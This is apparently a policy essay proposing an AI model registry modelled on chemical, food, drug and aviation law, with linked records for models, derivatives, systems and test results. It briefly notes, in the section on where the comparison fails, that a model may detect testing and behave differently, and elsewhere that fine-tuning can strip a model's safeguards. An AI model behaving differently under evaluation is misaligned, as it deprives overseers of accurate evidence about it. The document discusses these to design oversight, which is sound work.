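*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a 2020 blog post, is a thought experiment that models AI regulation on REACH. Companies would register AI systems for certain uses, such as face recognition and self-driving cars, and test them under agreed protocols. They would share data and costs, as chemical registrants do. After some years, other companies might gain the right to reuse the trained models. The post concedes that this works best where systems need similar data, and that there may be few such cases.

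McKernon and colleagues cite REACH as a precedent for their model registry, but took their idea of model families from drug registration. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts one entry for drugs that have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength, but requires a separate entry for a drug that is given by a different route.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) looked for ways to control risks that arise after a product leaves its maker. EU law requires sellers of chemicals that people could turn into explosives to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and they suggest that model developers might vet customers who want to make significant changes to a model. They also borrow from EU food law, which requires each business to know whom it bought from and whom it sold to, "one step back – one step forward".

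Two papers draw on chemical law to discuss unreleased AI models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes American rules for new chemicals. A company can make small quantities for research without notifying the EPA, but must assess the health risks and warn anyone exposed. To test the market for a chemical, it must apply for an exemption and state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people who will receive it. The paper recommends similar limits on who may use a powerful model inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH to interpret the AI Act's treatment of research. REACH distinguishes scientific research, normally on less than a tonne a year, from research aimed at developing a product. Under the same distinction, work to scale up a commercial model's capabilities could count as product development even before release.

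The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI policy can learn from fifty years of disputes over measuring chemical and radiation risks. But it grants that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and small tweaks can change how safe they are.

These writers focused mainly on testing, costs and early oversight. They gave less attention to the rules for deciding whether two products are the same, which are harder to transfer from chemicals to AI.

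### Do the concepts match?

A fixed set of weights resembles a well-defined substance, because anyone who holds a copy can identify it without asking the maker. A hash identifies weights more exactly than any laboratory instrument identifies a chemical. But models have no equivalent of the 80 per cent rule. A solvent that is 91 per cent m-xylene is still m-xylene, whereas fine-tuning may change every weight slightly. An agency couldn't sensibly set a tolerance for such changes either, since a very small one can remove a model's safety training.

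A deeper mismatch is that rival companies independently make the same toluene, while rival AI developers do not independently arrive at the same weights. REACH needs rules on who must register together because of this overlap between companies. If two AI models match, one is a copy of the other or both are copies of a third. Whether two models are the same is therefore mostly a question of whether one derives from the other, and it arises mostly between a developer and the people who have copied or altered its model. This also weakens the 2020 proposal for sharing costs, because competitors can share test methods but have few test results in common.

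Models also resemble UVCB substances, which ECHA identifies by their source and manufacturing process. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, so officials also need to know its starting weights, training data and training method. ECHA's rule that a significant change of source or process probably creates a new substance translates fairly well to models, since a new pre-training run creates a new model. But this information is hard to verify, because process is the weakest evidence in ECHA's scheme, and for a closed model a training record may be all officials get.

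The same recipe also gives less consistent results in AI. Two batches of lavender oil from the same field and the same still should be much alike, but two training runs on the same data, started from different random numbers, produce weights that Zhu and colleagues' lineage test classifies as unrelated. A finished model does not vary from batch to batch, so it is as easy to identify as a pure compound, though it is as hard to predict as a plant extract.

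Deployed systems resemble chemical mixtures, since a chatbot combines one or more models with other parts. An AI register that followed REACH would list the models but not the chatbot. That would be a mistake, because some of the other parts are dangerous only in combination. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI that plans and runs experiments, says that an apparently safe model can become dangerous when connected to unrestricted tools, purchasing systems or laboratory equipment. It concludes that the unit of regulation should be the whole arrangement of models, software, instruments, people, organisations and incentives. The paper is right about where the risk comes from, but nobody could write a usable identity criterion for an arrangement that includes people's incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) cited the fact that powerful systems now combine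 several models as a reason not to regulate models at all. It is at least as good a reason to record which models each system contains.

Chemical law does address mixtures. Under a separate EU regulation, companies must report the composition of certain hazardous mixtures to national bodies. According to ECHA's *Poison Centre Notifications Handbook* (2023), these bodies pass the information to poison centres, so that a doctor can find out what a child has swallowed. The mixture's label carries a code called a unique formula identifier.

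That code also lets a foreign supplier keep a mixture's composition secret from the importer. The HSA, Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains that the supplier can file the composition itself, through an entity based in the EU, and give the importer only the code, which the importer then cites in its own notification. A company that builds a product on a closed AI model needs a similar arrangement, since it can name the model but can't describe how the developer trained it.

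The chemical scheme works imperfectly, and its gaps show that linked records need somebody to check the links. Inspectors checked 1,597 mixtures in the first half of 2025, and 15 per cent of the labels lacked the code, according to CIRS Group's *1 in 5 Hazardous Mixtures Not Reported to Poison Centres, Says ECHA*. H2Compliance's *Are Your Mixtures Properly Notified to Poison Centres?* reports that 19 per cent of the mixtures that needed a notification had none, and that 17 per cent of notifications did not match the product's safety data sheet.

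The limits that companies set for a joint registration resemble a declared family of model versions. Under REACH, competing companies agree on these limits, and each has some reason to question what the others include because they all rely on the same hazard data, whereas an AI developer would declare its family alone. Limits on size and compute are also weak protection, because doubling a model's size has less predictable effects than doubling a dose. McKernon and colleagues' requirement that all members of a family have the same security and open-source status is more useful. Limits on test results, including how often the model refuses dangerous requests, would be better still.

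### Where the comparison fails

An inspector can buy a drum of solvent and send a sample to a laboratory, and testing won't change how the solvent behaves. With a closed model, the inspector can buy outputs but not the weights. The provider could serve the inspector a different model from the one other customers use, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Because models can be copied, the number of users or downloads would also be a better measure for a threshold than quantity. REACH starts at one tonne a year because the quantity of a chemical is a rough guide to exposure. But a single copy of a model can serve millions of people, and a thief needs to steal only one copy. The American limit on how many people may receive a new chemical could be applied to AI fairly easily, but the limit on quantity could not.

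A tin of paint keeps the same composition after it is sold, but a provider can change a hosted model overnight for every customer. The model's registry entry can therefore become wrong without anyone buying anything new, though the provider can also repair the model for everyone just as quickly. Open weights that people have already downloaded are more like paint, because the provider can't change or repair those copies.

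A chemical product's composition is probably also a better guide to its hazards than a model's weights are to its behaviour, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly. A toxicologist can look up decades of research on a product that is 95 per cent toluene, but knowing that a model is a lightly fine-tuned GPT-4o tells an engineer much less, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed. Chemicals can also be unexpectedly hazardous, for example because of toxic impurities, but an AI agency should ask for new tests after changes that a chemical agency could reasonably ignore.

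### Linked records

The comparison with chemicals is more useful for organising records than for defining when two things are the same. Each kind of thing gets its own record and number, and each record lists the other records it depends on.

| Record | Main contents | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal identity, affiliates, emergency contacts | Its base models |
| Base model | Training compute, description of data, open or closed weights, file hash, samples for lineage tests | Developer; any teacher model |
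| Derivative | What changed, compute used, whether safeguards changed, file hash | Immediate parents; any teacher model |
| Deployed system | Provider, purpose, release dates, daily hash of the configuration log | Every model it contains; other systems it takes data from |
| Test result | Date, tester, tools, instructions, computing budget, safeguards on or off | The model or system tested |

Capabilities appear only as dated test results, so a model keeps its number, and its earlier results, when somebody discovers a new ability.

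Food law's traceability rule, one step back and one step forward, keeps the records short. A derivative's record names only its immediate parents and any teacher model, and officials can follow the chain from record to record. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can easily identify the models derived directly from its own, because it knows its customers. It can also confirm each link, which makes it harder for a stranger to cite its model's registration number falsely.

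American law requires laboratories to register before they possess certain dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues would have companies register models just before public release, because early information about a model is unreliable and many models never reach the public. As a compromise, companies could file a short record when they first use a model internally and complete it before release. This would give officials some warning without asking for test results that do not exist yet.

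Links between records are easier to build in from the start than to add later. The European Union adopted a regulation in 2025 to bring chemicals data from different sources into one public platform, after decades of collecting it under separate laws. The EU's AI records already have the same defect on a smaller scale, because they do not link systems to models.

### Three outcomes for a modified model

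The three outcomes in ECHA's 2014 proposal for UVCB substances suit derivatives too.

| Outcome | Typical cases | What the modifier files |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the parent's entry | Exact copy; new file format; rounding to a precision that the agency has already tested for this model | At most the new file's hash |
| Shares it if justified | Fine-tuning; merging models that have the same base; rounding that nobody has tested | A short derivative record and new results on the parent's main safety tests |
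| Needs its own entry | Distilled student with new weights; merge of separately trained models; more than a third of the original compute added since the last full entry; removed safeguards; test results outside the family's limits | A full entry, still linked to the parent or teacher |

Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the table applies to everyone, including the original provider. It also counts all compute since the last full entry, so that small steps add up.

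As in ECHA's scheme, registrants with weaker evidence should have to explain more. The agency can confirm a model's parent if it can compare the two sets of weights. If the owner of a closed model offers only a training record, even a supposedly trivial change should go in the middle row.

Aviation has a close equivalent of the middle row's short record, which chemistry lacks. A company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues describe this certificate as covering both the new part and how the change affects the whole aircraft. Only an extensive redesign may need a new certificate in full. A derivative record would similarly supplement the base model's entry.

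Williams and colleagues would themselves register fewer modifiers. A modifier would have to register only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. One warning sign might be using more than a tenth of the compute threshold for original developers, which would be 10^24 FLOP under the EU's rule. The modifier would have to tell the authority which model it had changed, how, and what it planned to do with the result, and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

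This would spare most small companies any paperwork, but the problem with "knowingly" is that a company that weakened a model's refusals by accident, as in Qi's experiments, would not know it had anything to report. Rerunning a few automated safety tests, as the middle row requires, would catch some of these cases.

### Reusing another model's safety tests

Permission to share a registry entry should not include permission to rely on the parent model's test results. Chemical regulators learned to separate the question of whether two substances count as the same for administrative purposes from whether they pose the same hazards. For the largest AI models, the EU has a rule resembling the hazard test in a voluntary code of practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company may skip some of the work on a new model, such as hiring independent evaluators,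 if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know the model well. The code assumes this for the company's own models. It assumes it for other models only if the company has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights, which rules out most rivals' closed models.

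The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way in which the risk could arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Finally, it must have no known difference from the reference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for errors in the tests.

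None of this requires one model to descend from the other. A company could compare a small new model with a larger old one from a separate training run, although the two could never share an entry. Under the code, companies also make the comparison separately for each kind of risk. ECHA's 2014 paper had left open how far registrants should justify shared data separately for each hazard, but for AI the separate approach seems clearly better. A developer might reasonably reuse the parent model's results on biological weapons for a model fine-tuned on legal contracts, but should recheck the new model's refusals.

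The word "known" weakens the third condition. A fine-tuned model that has lost its safeguards will usually score no higher on capability tests than its parent, so it could easily pass the second condition, and it would fail the third only if someone had checked its safeguards. A register should therefore allow reuse only with new results on refusals and other safeguards.

If a reference model loses its status, a company that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. Links between test results would let an agency notify every such company the same day. Six months still seems long for a hosted model that the provider could restrict immediately. The rule also covers few companies. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, and the chapter's drafters assumed between 5 and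 15 such providers. Most people who fine-tune a model have no equivalent rule.

### One model, 5,000 products

Suppose a company called Tarn trains a base model and offers three versions of it: a general one, a coding one and a small, cheap one. Tarn keeps the weights on its own servers. Outside companies have made 400 fine-tuned models through Tarn's paid service. Of the 5,000 products built on this family of models, 4,200 use Tarn's versions directly and 800 use a fine-tuned model.

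The table is based on the assumptions that a capability register would list five dangerous capabilities and that outside companies can cite their existing company numbers instead of filing developer records.

| Unit | Entries | Stolen weights | New dangerous capability | Changed instructions | Fine-tune without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Base model | 1 | Helps to identify a copy | Only if someone retests the base model | No | No |
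| Every model | 404 | Helps to identify a copy and its version | If someone retests | No | If the modifier reran safety tests |
| Deployed system | 5,000 | No | Only in the product tested | With a log | Only in the product tested |
| Capability | At most 5 | No | If someone retests | No | No |
| Linked records | 5,405 | Helps to identify a copy and its version | If someone retests, with a list of products to check | With a log | If the modifier reran safety tests, with a list of products to check |

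No register would reveal the theft itself. A thief might copy the coding version and sell access to it under another name. An official who already suspected the new product could compare its answers with the samples in Tarn's record, and a match would justify demanding the weights. If the thief cited Tarn's registration number, Tarn would not recognise the thief as a customer. None of these registers would show that a thief was using the model privately.

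Suppose that in June a tester connects the coding version to new agent software and finds that it can carry out a cyberattack it could not manage in March. The result goes into that version's record. If 1,600 products use the version directly and another 300 use fine-tuned models made from it, officials can use the links to identify 1,900 products to check. They still have to find out which ones have the ability, because some fine-tuned models may have lost it and some products may lack the necessary tools. With only a register of systems, they would have 5,000 names and no basis for choosing which to check first.

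An overnight edit to a homework helper's instructions makes that one product abusive. Every model record remains correct, and the edit appears only in the product's log.

The last incident is the easiest to miss. A company fine-tunes the general version on ordinary customer-service conversations, and the new model answers dangerous questions that Tarn's version refuses. Its capabilities have not grown, and the fine-tuning used almost no compute. If the company reran Tarn's refusal tests, the drop in refusals would appear in the derivative's record, and the model would need its own entry. If the company skipped the tests, officials would learn of the problem only from a complaint, but they could then warn the makers of every other product built on the same fine-tuned model.

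### Cost

The work of keeping 5,405 records for one family depends mainly on what each record requires. The earlier estimate for Qwen models was 20 hours for a full entry and 15 minutes for a short record. At those rates, full entries for the base model and Tarn's three versions would take 80 hours, short records for the 400 fine-tuned models 100 hours, and short records for the 5,000 systems 1,250 hours. That is about 1,430 hours in total, less than one person's working year. Full entries for all the systems would take 100,000 hours.

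If 20 of the fine-tuned models needed full entries, that would add nearly 400 hours. Automated safety tests at $100 each would cost the 400 modifiers $40,000 in total. These figures are assumptions, and the real ones could easily be several times higher. But nearly nine-tenths of the hours are spent on systems, so a law could save most of the work by requiring system records only for high-risk uses or large audiences.

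At ECHA's recent pace of file reviews, officials could not cover even this one family in a year, so they would have to read Tarn's four full entries closely and sample the rest.

### False precision

Exact hashes and test scores may give officials more confidence in a register than it deserves. Some poison centre notifications did not match their safety data sheets, though they were presumably precise too. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that American agencies in the 1970s drew very different risk estimates from the same studies of chemicals because they made different assumptions. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, thought the exercise suffered from "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" and could become a permanent excuse for delay.

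The National Academy of Sciences responded to those disputes in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book, which separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. The same separation would help a model registry. An entry should contain test results, with their conditions and margins of error, but no verdict that the model is "safe". For each link, it should also show whether the provider has only claimed it, the other company has confirmed it, or the agency has tested it.

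The register would still depend on judgement, because whoever chooses the standard tests and the limits of a family will decide many cases in advance. Political pressure can change those choices. In 2025 a US executive order told the nuclear regulator to reconsider its long-standing assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The order cited no supporting evidence, according to the essay. An AI agency should at least publish its default assumptions and its reasons for them, so that outsiders can see when the assumptions change.

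### Open weights

The design is weakest if Tarn publishes its weights, because Tarn can then no longer vet the people who modify the model or confirm links, and anonymous users will not file derivative records. McKernon and colleagues argue that open models may need stricter checks before release, because afterwards no one can cut off access from a single point.

The register's rules could call for developers to run the most important test before publishing a model. Tarn would fine-tune away its model's safeguards, test the resulting model, and put the result in the base model's entry. The EU's code already has similar provisions for the largest models, under which companies should test safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards.

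That test could also spare many modifiers any work. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream developers could be exempt if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. If Tarn's model passed, the 400 fine-tuned models would need little more than the name of their parent, which the sites that host them could collect. If it failed, officials would know before the release to plan for copies without safeguards. Like any other result, this one would need a date, because someone may later find a better way to train the same weights.
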